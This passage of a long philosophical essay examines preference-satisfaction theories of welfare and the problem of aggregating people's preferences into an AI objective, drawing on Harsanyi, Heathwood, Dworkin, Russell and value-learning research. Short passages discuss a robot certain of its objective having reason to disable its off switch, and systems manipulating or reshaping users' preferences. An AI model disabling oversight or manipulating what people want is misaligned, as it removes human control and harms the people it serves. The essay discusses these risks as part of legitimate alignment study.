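# Combining people's preferences into one objective for AI: preference-satisfaction theories of welfare and the problem of aggregation

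## What does it mean to make people's preferences a machine's objective?

A preference-satisfaction theory of welfare is the view that a person is better off the more fully the world fulfils their preferences. Philosophers also call it desire-satisfaction theory or preferentism, and many economists take it for granted. In AI research, it has suggested an objective for machines, which is to find out what people prefer and bring about as much of it as possible. Finding out what even one person wants is difficult. An objective that covers everyone also requires a way to combine many people's preferences, and economists and philosophers were debating whether that was possible long before AI existed.

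### A theory of what is good for people

"Welfare" or "well-being" means what is good for a person, which can differ from what is morally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients, but may or may not be good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Preference theorists hold that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. Chris Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) gives the standard form of this view, in which a desire is fulfilled when the desired state of affairs comes about, even if the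 person feels nothing and never learns of it, and fulfilling a stronger desire brings a greater benefit.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), the economist John Harsanyi supported the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare by looking at what people want. They want actual money, success, love and respect, and would not settle for an illusion of having them, even one they could never tell from the real thing. They also want things for others. Parents who make great sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and Harsanyi thought it absurd to describe this as a roundabout pursuit of the parents' own pleasure. These observations count against hedonism, but they give less reason to favour preferences over an objective list, since a list can also include real achievement and real friends.

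Harsanyi needed his other reason, deference to each person's own judgement, to reject the list. His example is Peter, a gifted young man who could become a good mathematician or historian and chooses history. An observer might fairly say that Peter has chosen wrongly because he has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects, or how long his interest will last. But an observer who says that mathematics is simply the more valuable activity, when Peter has no wish to choose on that basis, has no argument to offer him. Harsanyi thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by other people's values, and said he could not imagine what a rational case that those values were superior would look like.

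The philosopher T. M. Scanlon had argued the reverse, that people desire friendship because they see that it is good for them. Harsanyi replied that they know this only from experience of how friends meet their needs and wishes, and that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures with no desire for company. The dispute is over whether friendship benefits the rare person who really has no interest in friends. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that it does nothing for such a person as that it benefits them anyway. Readers who disagree will want an objective-list theory, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they desire them.

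Economists also had a practical reason to focus on preferences. People make many of their choices in public, where others can observe them, but happiness can be observed only through introspection. Preferences appeal to engineers for the same reason, because a machine can record choices.

### Actual and informed preferences

People make mistakes, so deference to their preferences needs a qualification. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A would work best and medicine B would do very little, but Ron wants B because he wrongly believes it is better. His *actual preference*, the one he expresses in words and choices, is for B. His *informed preference*, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. Harsanyi wanted ethics and welfare economics to define Ron's interests by his informed preference. He still regarded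 this as deference because it relies on Ron's own wish to get well and corrects his mistake about the drugs.

Harsanyi concedes in a note that an observer who works out Ron's informed preferences has to rely on the observer's own best information. Two observers who disagree about the medicine will therefore attribute different informed preferences to him. A machine would face the same limit, and in practice it would attribute to Ron the preferences he would have if he shared its beliefs. The definition of informed preferences also leaves open what anyone may do about Ron's mistake. Harsanyi accepted coercion against self-damaging behaviour only where the damage would be intolerable or would seriously hurt bystanders.

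Some preference theorists don't correct people's preferences for missing information. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. On the uncorrected theory, eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his later desires. The theorist doesn't have to guess what an ideally informed man would want, but does have to forecast everything that eating the slice will lead to.

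### Preferences as numbers

A *utility function* represents one person's preferences by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds one from three holidays. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order record that ranking, but they carry no information about how far apart the cities stand. To measure the distances, offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives

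u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The 0 and the 1 were free choices. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok moves to 4, with no change in the preferences described. Any function u′ = a·u + b, with a positive, serves as well as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit serve equally well for temperature. (The method assumes that the traveller can rank every pair of options without going in circles, and values a lottery at the average of its prizes.)

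A second traveller with the same ranking and the same point of indifference would also have utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. Yet the three holidays may range from torment to bliss for one traveller and be almost equally dreary for the other. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from these utilities which of them gains more from a week in Cardiff.

### Learning what people want

*Value learning* means having a machine infer what people want or value from their choices, ratings or words, instead of writing its objective by hand. The motive is that a machine acts as programmed, and its program may not match what its makers intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, makes this point in *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the problem by Nate Soares. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist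 Stuart Russell gives the example of social media, where an algorithm whose objective is clicks can learn to manipulate users so that their clicking becomes easier to predict.

One form of value learning works from behaviour. In reinforcement learning a program learns how to behave from rewards; in inverse reinforcement learning it observes behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a long critique of preference-based objectives, give the model of choice that most researchers use:

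P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)]).

The probability that a person makes choice c grows with its expected utility. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β increases the person picks the best option more reliably. Given a record of choices, the program searches for the utilities that make the record likely. It can go wrong when people's behaviour does not match their preferences. Harsanyi describes a smoker, Jack, who has decided to quit and has gone to a doctor for help but keeps smoking. Harsanyi thinks Jack really prefers to quit, but the program would probably infer the opposite from a log of his cigarettes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows the problem is general. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues some preferences sensibly and a person who has the opposite preferences and consistently acts against them. Favouring the simpler explanation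 does not reliably rule out the second possibility.

People also behave differently when they know that a machine is learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Russell works through a small example in his 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. A paperclip is worth 49 cents to the human and a staple 51 cents, but the robot does not know these values at first. The human first makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot then makes ninety paperclips, fifty of each, or ninety staples. Taken alone, the best first move is to make two staples, worth $1.02. However, the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make ninety more, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers near-indifference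 and makes fifty of each, for a total of $51.00. The human therefore does best by making one of each to teach the robot, despite slightly preferring staples.

In the other form of value learning, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers fit a *reward model*, a function that gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick, and then train the system to produce high-scoring answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, used hired labellers who were given instructions and about 100 sample comparisons. The researchers warned that testing a model on the same labellers shows only that it has learned to suit them, not whether their judgements capture what people really care about.

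Preferences have since become the usual stand-in for values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82% treated preferences as a proxy for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined values at all. They started with four much-cited papers and collected others that cite them. Three of those four have titles that mention learning from human preferences or feedback, so the percentages describe the research that grew out of preference training better than they describe AI safety as a whole.

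### Russell's three principles

The clearest proposal to make human preferences a machine's whole purpose comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). It consists of three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What the machine learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

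Russell means preferences in the widest sense, covering everything a person might care about, however far in the future. He avoids the word "values" because it leads critics to ask whose values he plans to install. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes his answer that the machine should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. This plan would build Harsanyi's deference to people's own preferences into machines.

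The second principle is there for safety. Suppose a robot judges that a plan is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40 to its user. Acting at once has an average value of 10, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, and the user knows which value is correct and stops only the bad plan, the average rises to 30 (half of 60). An uncertain robot thus has a reason to leave its off switch alone, whereas a robot sure of its objective has a reason to disable the switch. The argument depends on a user who, unlike Jack, knows what they want and acts on it. It also involves only one user. If the plan would hurt a neighbour, the user's decision to let it proceed is poor evidence of what the neighbour prefers.

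It might also be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them, which Russell lists among the open problems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) sharpens this worry: if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, a system that respects people's agency does no better than one that has shaped what they want.

### Three senses of "preference"

Ron in his sickbed, a paid labeller and a user beside an off switch all have preferences, but not all in the same sense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three senses. *Elicited preferences* are whatever a survey, rating task or choice experiment records. *Self-regarding preferences*, which they call welfare preferences, concern the person's own life and exclude other people's welfare. *All-things-considered preferences* include the person's concern for others and moral views.

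Their example is a survey in which users say whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. If the aim is to give these users what they would enjoy, counting every answer equally seems right. But a user who says yes can still prefer that nobody release such a model, out of concern for the law and for writers. The survey has no question about that, so adding up its answers cannot reveal how many users feel this way. A labeller's verdicts are even less closely tied to anyone's welfare. Someone who marks an answer as harmful is applying a standard of harmfulness, and the system's choice of answer may not affect her own welfare at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that elicited preferences are information about what matters, and are seldom what matters itself. That seems right, and it means that a designer has to decide what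 a total is meant to measure before choosing what to ask people.

Even if the designer has decided, and knows every person's preferences perfectly, there is still no single objective, for three reasons. First, people have preferences about one another's lives. Parents want their children to flourish, and other people want their neighbours to be poorer than themselves, or to live by a religion the neighbours reject. Second, the strengths of different people's preferences have no common unit. Russell describes a simple machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, and a theorem of Harsanyi's supports weighted sums of that kind, but the two travellers' numbers cannot be added until somebody decides how to convert one scale to the other. Third, preferences conflict. Russell told Gardels that an action affecting only Chinese people or only Americans can follow that group's preferences,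 but when an action affects both and they disagree, somebody's preferences have to give way, whether a machine or the United Nations makes the choice.

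## Which of a person's preferences concern that person's own welfare?

People want their children to flourish, their team to win and distant wars to end. If a person's welfare consists in having their preferences fulfilled, all of these preferences seem to count towards it, even if they have little to do with how the person's own life goes. Philosophers call this the *scope problem*. Anyone who wants an AI to make people better off has to solve it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the AI has succeeded.

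### The stranger and the atoms

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in 1984. A traveller meets a stranger who apparently has a fatal disease, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the traveller never learns that the stranger later recovers. If fulfilling any desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes the traveller's life go better, which Parfit found implausible. In a more extreme example from Shelly Kagan in 1998, somebody wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is.

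Harsanyi dealt with Ron's case by correcting his beliefs, but the traveller has made no mistake to correct. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, separates the scope problem from the problem of worthless desires, such as the desire to have exactly 92 friends. Kagan's example about atoms arguably involves a worthless desire too. The traveller's wish for the stranger to recover is a better test of the scope problem, because it makes perfect sense and still seems to have nothing to do with the traveller's own good.

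Perhaps the only problem is that the traveller never learns of the recovery. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that a fulfilled desire benefits people only while they still have the desire and are aware that it has come true. He describes an author in a repressive country whose friend smuggles his manuscript out and publishes it to acclaim, but who never hears of its success. Unlike the traveller's desire, the author's is about his own life, yet he too seems to gain nothing. Forrester thinks that if the traveller did hear of the recovery, the relief would show that the traveller was now better off. Barrett's intuition is that the traveller would be no better off, even after keeping the wish for years and getting the news at once. The relief itself may benefit the traveller, but a hedonist could agree with that. Awareness is not enough to make a fulfilled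 desire beneficial, because people sometimes do what they most want even though it leaves them worse off, and know exactly how it turned out.

### Overvold's argument from self-sacrifice

Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, turned such cases into a general argument against theories that identify a person's interest with what that person most wants:

1. In an act of self-sacrifice, the agent acts voluntarily, knows the consequences, and passes up an alternative that would have been better for the agent.
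2. What people do voluntarily is what they most want to do, all things considered.
3. If a person's good is whatever that person most wants when fully informed, an informed voluntary act is always the best one for the person who does it.
4. No alternative could then have been better for the agent, so nobody can ever sacrifice themselves.

Overvold describes a father of modest means who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His one asset is a large life-insurance policy, and he kills himself, disguising it as an accident, so that they can go. They graduate and live happily. The theory implies that he did what was best for himself.

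Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, rejects the third step. A theory that ranks possible lives by which one the person now prefers does rule out self-sacrifice. But a theory can instead score each life by adding up the desires that would be fulfilled in it and subtracting those that would not, with stronger desires counting for more. The father prefers the short life, but the long one would have brought him decades of fulfilled desires, easily enough to outweigh his recurring guilt about college and make it the better life for him. Heathwood can therefore say that the father sacrificed some of his own welfare, while still counting his desire for his sons' education as part of that welfare.

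The reply assumes that a well-informed person can prefer a life with less desire fulfilment. To show this is possible, Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice. She can have a life of decadence, and desires that suit it, while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. She sees that the life of decadence would fulfil far more of her desires, but still chooses the life of toil.

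The father and the Samaritan both lose a great deal later on, but smaller sacrifices are harder for Heathwood to explain. He considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends but spends Friday night at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She wants to be there more than at the disco, so it may look as though she has lost nothing. Heathwood's answer, which works well enough for Alice, is that at the disco she would have formed new desires, such as to dance to a particular song or with a particular partner, and their fulfilment counts too. If she would instead have spent the whole evening there wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that she lost anything by volunteering.

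Summing preference satisfaction over a person's whole life gives the wrong answer in a case that Heathwood later raised himself, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). Two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full and lets the other have it. She craves the slice all evening but never wishes she had chosen differently, and nothing else in her life depends on it. At every moment she has the outcome she most prefers, so the sum implies that she did best for herself, even though she went without the pizza for her friend's sake.

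Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, would explain the pizza by denying Overvold's second step. Someone who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution, when she could be in the park, feels that she is acting against her stronger desire, and Mariqueo-Russell thinks she is right. A desire can move people more or less than its strength would suggest. The clearest evidence comes from depression. One depressed man had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it so that he could cope with his son's wedding. On the day, he could not get out of bed. It would be perverse to conclude that he did not really want to go. But if the strength of a desire can differ this much from how strongly it motivates someone, an observer cannot infer how strong a desire is from what a person does.

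### Leaving some desires out

Most preference theorists respond to the scope problem by counting only some desires. The simplest restriction is to desires about one's own life. This rules out the desires about the stranger and the atoms, but it also rules out a fan's desire for her team to win. Heathwood objects that if this is her heart's desire, a victory is surely good for her, and that no hedonist would leave out her pleasure in it. It is also hard to tell which desires are about one's own life. Mariqueo-Russell gives the example of a desire to help a friend learn to ride a bike. The desire is partly about the helper, but if she has to buy the bike at considerable cost, it seems wrong to say that she gains as much as she would from an equally strong desire for something of her own.

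Overvold proposed a stricter test, under which a desire counts only if it logically cannot come true unless the person exists at the time. The father's desire fails because his sons can graduate after his death. But the desire to do one's duty passes, since nobody can do their duty without existing. Barrett points out that people who sacrifice a great deal to do their duty would then count as having benefited from doing it, which is the result Overvold wanted to avoid.

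Heathwood's 2019 proposal restricts the kind of desire that counts towards welfare, but not what the desire can be about. He distinguishes being disposed to act to get something from finding it attractive and looking forward to it with some enthusiasm. Only desires of the second kind count. The friend who gave up the pizza was disposed to give it away, but she was attracted to eating it, so she lost out. A smoker who forces himself through a month without cigarettes has a bad month, even though at each moment he does what he has most resolved to do. Heathwood accepts that giving the slice away may have been best for the friend if guilt would have spoiled it for her, or if the other friend's pleasure delighted her.

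Mariqueo-Russell replies that some people sacrifice themselves eagerly, such as a parent who finds the prospect of saving her children thrilling. This objection is weaker than it looks when the parent dies, because Heathwood can still count the loss of everything she would have gone on to enjoy. Mild anhedonia, a condition in which people feel little enthusiasm for anything, raises the more serious objection. People with this condition still pursue things, and it is hard to believe that they never benefit from getting them.

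Barrett's own solution is that something is good for people to the extent that they want it *for their own sake*. A woman who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake rather than hers. He wants the same thing equally strongly either way, so Barrett concludes that desires have a further feature, the person for whose sake one has them. The traveller wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery did not benefit the traveller. Critics may find it odd that a traveller who somehow wanted the recovery for the traveller's own sake would benefit from it. Barrett replies that such a desire is either the start of a real attachment, in which case the benefit is believable, or as pointless as wanting 92 friends.

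Heathwood and Barrett agree that a father who longs to see straight A's on his son's report card benefits when he sees them. Barrett adds that people in close relationships want the other person's life to go well partly for their own sake. If they are right, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' category of welfare preferences is too narrow to capture everything that is good for a parent, because it excludes preferences about other people's welfare.

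### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen had drawn a related distinction in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, where he objected that preference theories make people egoists by definition. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his illustration. If knowing that others suffer torture makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*. Sympathy makes other people's fortunes part of your own welfare, whereas commitment, in Sen's phrase, "drives a wedge" between what people choose and what is good for them.

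A theory that counts every preference cannot draw this distinction between what a person chooses and what benefits that person, since fulfilling the wish to stop the torture would benefit whoever has it. Heathwood's attraction test is one way for a preference theorist to restore the distinction. Someone who visits a depressed friend with a sinking heart, when he longs for a walk, acts from commitment, and on Heathwood's view the visit fulfils no desire that counts towards his welfare.

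### A coat or a pair of shoes

Suppose a mother can afford either a winter coat for herself or a pair of shoes for her son, and she buys the shoes. She may act from self-interest, because he falls ill when his feet are wet and she loses wages when she stays at home with him. She may act from love, because she is drawn to the thought of him warm and dry and would enjoy that more than the coat. Or she may act from duty, longing for the coat all winter but buying the shoes because she thinks a parent must clothe her child first.

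Now let a program watch her, using the model of choice from the previous section. With two options it becomes

P(shoes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · D)),

where D is the utility of the shoes minus the utility of the coat. If she buys for her son nine times out of ten in choices like this one, and we fix the unit by setting β to 1, then D = ln 9, or about 2.2. The program learns that number and no more. With invented figures for what lies behind it, the three motives look like this:

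| Motive | Good the coat does her | Good the shoes do her | Pull of duty towards the shoes | Fitted difference D | Change in her welfare from choosing shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 3 | 5.2 | 0 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
| Love | 3 | 5.2 | 0 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
| Duty | 3 | 0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | −3 |

The fitted utility function predicts her purchases equally well in every row, but in the last row it misstates her welfare by 5.2 and has the wrong sign. The figure for love depends on the theory of welfare. A theorist who counts only desires about one's own life would enter −3 there too, before adding any pleasure she takes in her son's comfort.

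The fitted function isn't useless. A machine that shops on her behalf should probably buy the shoes, because that is what she would do herself, whatever her reasons. It goes wrong if it reports that her life is improving, or if someone enters its number as her share in a total of everyone's welfare. (Whether her wishes for her son belong in a total that already includes him is a separate question.)

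Better inference about what people are pursuing does not settle whether they are pursuing it for their own good. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the usual assumption that the person already acts almost optimally. They study people who are still learning how to get what they want, and prove when an observer can and cannot work out the reward behind their behaviour. This would help with a mother who makes mistakes because she is new to budgeting, but it would not show whether she is learning to serve her own good or her son's. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning: it recovers people's preferences but not why they value an outcome. It would recover the same preference for shoes whether the mother wanted them in order to keep her wages or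 for her son's comfort.

### What further data could separate

Some motives that lead to the same choice lead to different choices when the circumstances change. Suppose the boy's grandmother offers to look after him whenever he is ill. We should then expect the mother to buy the coat if she was protecting her wages, but still to buy the shoes if she acts from love or duty.

It is harder to tell love from duty by a mother's choices, because both lead her to put her son first. Suppose the shop has sold out of children's shoes, so she can buy the coat with a clear conscience. A mother who was looking forward to his warm feet will be disappointed, while one who was only doing her duty may be relieved. Both buy the coat and differ only in how they feel about it, so a machine would have to ask them or observe their reactions. But people who make sacrifices often hide them, as the friend who gave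 up the pizza did when she said she couldn't eat another thing. Heathwood grants that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true.

Experimenters have made considerable progress in separating self-interest from other motives using choices alone. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two ways of paying themselves and another player, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. The random variation matters because a single choice can fit several motives. Suppose a player chooses 3 each over 4 for herself and 1 for the other. She may value the other's payoff at more than half her own, or she may just dislike being ahead. A second choice, between 2 each and 2 for herself with 5 for the other, can distinguish these motives. If she values the other's payoff, she will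 take the unequal split, but if she only dislikes being ahead, she has no reason to prefer either. From many such choices, Stanley and colleagues estimated separate weights for self-interest, altruism, dislike of being behind and dislike of being ahead. Most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff, and about nine times as much on their own.

These weights still depend on which equation is used. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidates and found one that fitted the group best, but 37 of the 73 people were fitted better by a differently built equation, in which players judge payoffs as gains or losses relative to the midpoint of 3. They also warn that if an equation has no term for some motive, its other terms can pick up that motive's effect. They deliberately left social norms and self-image out of their own equations. So a player who shares because she thinks she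 ought to will probably look like one who values the other's payoff, which erases Sen's distinction between the two motives.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, put other people's rewards inside a person's own. With two people, the model is

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ · r₂.

Here r₁ is what the first person gets out of the situation personally, r₂ is the same for the second, and λ₁ is the first person's altruism, which is zero for an egoist, one for someone who values both equally, and negative for someone hostile. An observer who sees only one fixed group generally cannot separate these parts, since changes in r₁ or r₂ can offset a change in λ₁. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who sees each person in two groups that differ enough in how events unfold can recover λ exactly and each r up to a constant. This works because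 changes in r₁ or r₂ that offset a change in λ₁ in one group do not offset it in the other.

They tested the idea on simulated chefs who worked in pairs and slightly disliked helping one another. Observing one pair gave an error of 0.076 for altruism and 0.225 for the chefs' own rewards, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Spreading the same amount of data over all three pairs reduced these errors to 0.008 and 0.016. When they used a rival method to build a helper from one pair's behaviour, making the helper more altruistic didn't benefit its partner and sometimes harmed it, because the method had wrongly estimated what the partner wanted.

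The simulated chefs followed the model that the method assumes, but real families do not. The proof assumes that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone, but a mother cares more about her son than about her colleagues, so watching her at work would reveal little about λ at home. The proof also assumes that people know one another's rewards and respond to one another in a stable way.

Suppose all of this held, and an observer knew the mother's r and λ exactly. Her r₁ favours the coat by 3, and λ₁ · r₂ favours the shoes by 5.2. If the second term is sympathy, her welfare is the whole of R₁ and the shoes were good for her. If it is commitment, her welfare is r₁ alone and the shoes were bad for her. The data are the same in both cases, so the observer would need a theory of welfare and some evidence of how she feels to tell them apart.

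The model handles commitments that benefit nobody even less well. The philosopher Robert Adams describes a person who tells the truth, or refuses to demean herself, even though this leaves her much worse off and helps no one else. Because no other person's reward rises, a program that fitted the model to her choices would have to include her honesty in r₁, her own reward, and would record her loss as a gain.

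## Should preferences about other people's lives count?

An *external preference* is a preference about what other people do, have or are, such as a mother's wish for her son to have dry feet. The son wants dry feet too. If a machine that adds up everyone's preferences counts both wishes, it gives his dry feet more weight than those of a boy with no parents. If it leaves out the mother's wish, it ignores something that may matter to her more than anything in her own life.

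### The segregated law school

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for leaving such preferences out in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books. He compares two rejected applicants. In 1945 the University of Texas Law School rejected Sweatt, a black man, because state law admitted only whites. In 1970 the University of Washington's law school rejected DeFunis, who was Jewish, although it would have taken a black applicant with his marks. Dworkin thought Washington could defend its policy by the good it did the community, so he needed to explain why Texas could not defend segregation the same way. Texas law firms wanted white lawyers and expected to lose business if they hired black ones. Former students would have given less money to a mixed school. Most Texans probably preferred segregation, and Dworkin accepts that their preferences might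 have prevailed even after allowing for how strongly others wanted integration.

Dworkin's answer starts from why adding up preferences looks fair. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, and more people want the pool, it builds the pool, unless the theatre-goers want theirs much more strongly. The decision doesn't depend on whether swimmers are better people. External preferences undermine this fairness. Suppose medicine is scarce, and many healthy citizens want white patients to have it before black patients who need it more. If officials count that preference, black patients suffer because of what other people think of them. Kinder preferences can have a similar effect. If townspeople who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, swimmers benefit from those people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin called this double counting and concluded that only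 self-regarding preferences, which he called "personal", should enter the total.

Even that would not always be enough. A white student's wish for white classmates concerns his own company, but he often has it because he despises black people. Where prejudice is common, Dworkin argues, no practical test can separate such a wish for certain company from the prejudice behind it, so no total of preferences can fairly justify a policy that disadvantages the despised group. The same applies to arguments that rely on prejudice indirectly, such as the claim that segregated factories run more efficiently because the workers are prejudiced. Washington could defend its policy without such arguments, by saying that more black lawyers would mean better legal services for black people, or simply that a more equal society is more just.

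### Who has been counted twice?

Suppose that in Dworkin's town 50 people want the theatre for their own use and 40 want the pool for theirs. Another 20 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. All the preferences are equally strong. The theatre wins by 50 to 40 if only self-regarding preferences count, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 if all preferences count.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to Dworkin that leaving out people like the 20 is "undercounting", which denies *them* equal concern. C. Edwin Baker had already called it "half counting". The law professor Howard Chang agrees with them in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), although he ends up close to Dworkin's conclusion. He thinks the larger tally looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. The disagreement is about what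 the total measures. The 60 to 50 total is correct as a count of the people who favor each option, since each of the 20 is counted once, but it overcounts the people who stand to gain from the pool, because only 40 will ever use it.

Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase "double counting" only as a summary of his argument. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, gave the argument a different basis. His example is a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, because of who they are. The Nazi's political theory is that people's preferences do not all deserve the equal weight that utilitarians give them. Dworkin argues that utilitarians cannot be neutral about this preference in the way they can about a taste for swimming, because if their theory is true, the Nazi's is false and officials have a reason to defeat it.

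But there may be no contradiction here. As Chang points out, a utilitarian can believe that Nazism is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count the preferences of those who go on believing it. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) adds that if the Nazi's preference won such a count, it would do so on utilitarian grounds, which would undermine the Nazi's own claim to be right. The utilitarian's position would still be strange. Chang compares this utilitarian to a "political pollster" who acts on views he thinks baseless because they are popular, at the expense of people who don't share them.

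Dworkin's restatement also draws the line in an odd place. It would exclude the political preferences of people who follow John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, since that theory too is a rival to utilitarianism. Yet it has no grip on a white man who has no political theory and wishes black people well, but takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. Chang would exclude his partiality as well. People add up preferences in order to show equal concern for everyone, he argues, and counting wishes that show unequal concern defeats the purpose. This is the most defensible version of Dworkin's argument, but it depends on that purpose. Harsanyi once derived utilitarianism from what self-interested people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be, and nothing in that derivation rules out external preferences. (Harsanyi later accepted Dworkin's exclusion anyway.)

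Chang thinks Dworkin went too far in also excluding self-regarding preferences that rest on moral views. Some people spend hours recycling because they think it right. If their satisfaction doesn't count, a planner would see only the burden of those hours and have a reason to make them stop. Chang would count people's moral views where they govern their own lives, but not other people's. The white student is a hard case for this rule, since he wants something for himself but can have it only if the school keeps Sweatt out. His case illustrates why some critics, mentioned in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference*, doubt that there is a clear line between the two kinds of preference.

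### The arithmetic of affection

A small model shows how much difference external preferences can make, even when they are all kind. Let g be the good a person gets from their own life, measured in the same unit for everyone. A and B are friends, and each one's utility is their own g plus half of the other's utility. C has no friends and cares about nobody else.

u(A) = g(A) + ½ u(B)

u(B) = g(B) + ½ u(A)

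u(C) = g(C)

Adding the first two lines gives u(A) + u(B) = g(A) + g(B) + ½[u(A) + u(B)], and therefore

u(A) + u(B) = 2[g(A) + g(B)].

A unit of good given to A or B adds 2 to the total, while a unit given to C adds only 1, because A and B each gain half of whatever the other gains. When A gains 1, B gains ½ as a result, A then gains ¼ from B's gain, and so on, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. A planner who maximised the total would therefore rather give A something worth 1 than give C something worth 1.9.

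For any number of people, write their utilities and goods as columns u and g, and let W be the matrix whose entry W(i, j) is the weight that person i puts on person j's utility. Then

u = g + Wu, so u = (I − W)⁻¹g = (I + W + W² + W³ + …)g,

where I is the identity matrix. The weight of person j's good in the total is the sum of column j of (I − W)⁻¹. Call it c(j). It satisfies

c(j) = 1 + Σᵢ W(i, j) c(i).

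People count once for themselves and again for each person who cares about them, and being cared about by a popular person adds more weight than being cared about by an unpopular one. For A, B and C, the rows of (I − W)⁻¹ are (4/3, 2/3, 0), (2/3, 4/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the columns add up to their weights, which are 2, 2 and 1.

The series converges if the weights each person puts on others add up to less than 1. If A and B gave each other's utility full weight, the terms would never shrink. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when interdependent utilities settle into definite values, using the theory of matrices in which each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row.

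Suppose C grows fond of A, with the same weight of ½, but A does not return the feeling. The weights become 8/3 for A and 7/3 for B but stay at 1 for C, so C's fondness has put C further behind. This illustrates Dworkin's worry that people disadvantaged by external preferences may have no way to correct the imbalance.

A defender of Hart could object that the doubling is only a matter of scale, since the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose each person instead gets one unit of influence to divide among the people they care about, including themselves. A's utility was 4/3 of A's own good plus 2/3 of B's, so A gives 2/3 of the unit to A's own good and 1/3 to B's, and B does the reverse. In the original example, A, B and C then all count for 1, and A and B gain no advantage from their friendship. But once C is fond of A, C's influence is spread over three people, and C's good counts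 for ½ while A's counts for 4/3. Hart might say that C gave the influence away. Yet C would still rather have a unit of good than see A have it, even though the total rises more if A gets it.

### Being glad and being concerned

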